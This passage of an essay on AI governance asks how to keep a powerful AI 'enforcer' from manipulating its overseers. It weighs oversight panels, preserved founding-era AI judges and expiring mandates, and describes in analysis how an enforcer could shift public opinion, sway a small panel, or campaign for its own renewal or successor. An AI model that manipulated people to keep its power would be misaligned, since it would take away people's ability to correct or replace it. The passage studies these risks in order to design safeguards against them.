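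A small body is easier to influence than a whole population. If a nine-member panel is split five to four, persuading one member of the majority reverses the decision. The members also belong to the public whose opinions the enforcer may have shifted, so they might approve a shift because their own opinions have shifted too. They would need the enforcer's data to judge whether a raid had been necessary. Choosing members at random for short terms and banning private contact with the enforcer would help, but the members would still lack an independent view of the evidence.

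Neyman suggests that the watchman could resolve unclear rules by simulating a panel of people and following the agreement they would reach. If it used this method to approve its own influence on people, it would replace their consent with a prediction of what they would agree to.

Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving AI systems, or perhaps digital copies of human minds, that understand an institution's original goals, and restarting them from scratch to judge new situations. The enforcer couldn't have influenced such a judge, which could compare today's opinions with the values of the founding generation. But the judge would learn about the present from a summary that someone had to write. Using it would also give people who lived before the enforcer a permanent say over changes that their descendants might have good reasons to want.

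### A mandate that expires

The enforcer's mandate could end on a fixed date unless people renewed it. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) similarly proposes that a convention drafting a constitution for a world with advanced AI could adopt a temporary one for a year and then negotiate again. With an expiry date, the enforcer would have to persuade people to keep it, whereas without one, its opponents would have to persuade people to remove it. If renewal required all five major powers to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of renewal would be 59%. The enforcer could raise this only to 66% by making one power certain to agree, so it would have to win over several governments to stay in power. However, any one of the powers could demand concessions in return for its vote.

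Regular renewal can also become automatic. A commenter on Goertzel's proposal noted that Britain introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed it every year since. A reader of MacAskill's post noted that a series of longer and longer temporary constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. MacAskill calls the general danger "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

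Each term an enforcer serves could make its next renewal more likely, as people forget how to manage without it. If its chance of renewal stayed at 50%, it would have a 3% chance of being renewed five times in a row. If its chance rose over the five votes from 50% to 70%, 85%, 95% and 99%, that figure would be 28%. A check on influence during each term could miss this trend, so designers would also need to compare support for the enforcer with a baseline from the first term.

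The enforcer has a whole term to influence the voters or governments that decide whether to renew it, so expiry depends on the other safeguards. These voters or governments also need a real alternative. If a vote against renewal meant an immediate arms race, people might vote for an enforcer they disliked. The powers could prepare a replacement in advance and let people choose between the two.

A single, nonrenewable term would remove the enforcer's incentive to campaign for another. But if its goal was lasting peace, it could still gain by persuading people to choose a successor that would continue its work. To prevent this, its reward would have to stop when its term ended, which would give it less reason to prevent attacks that would happen later.
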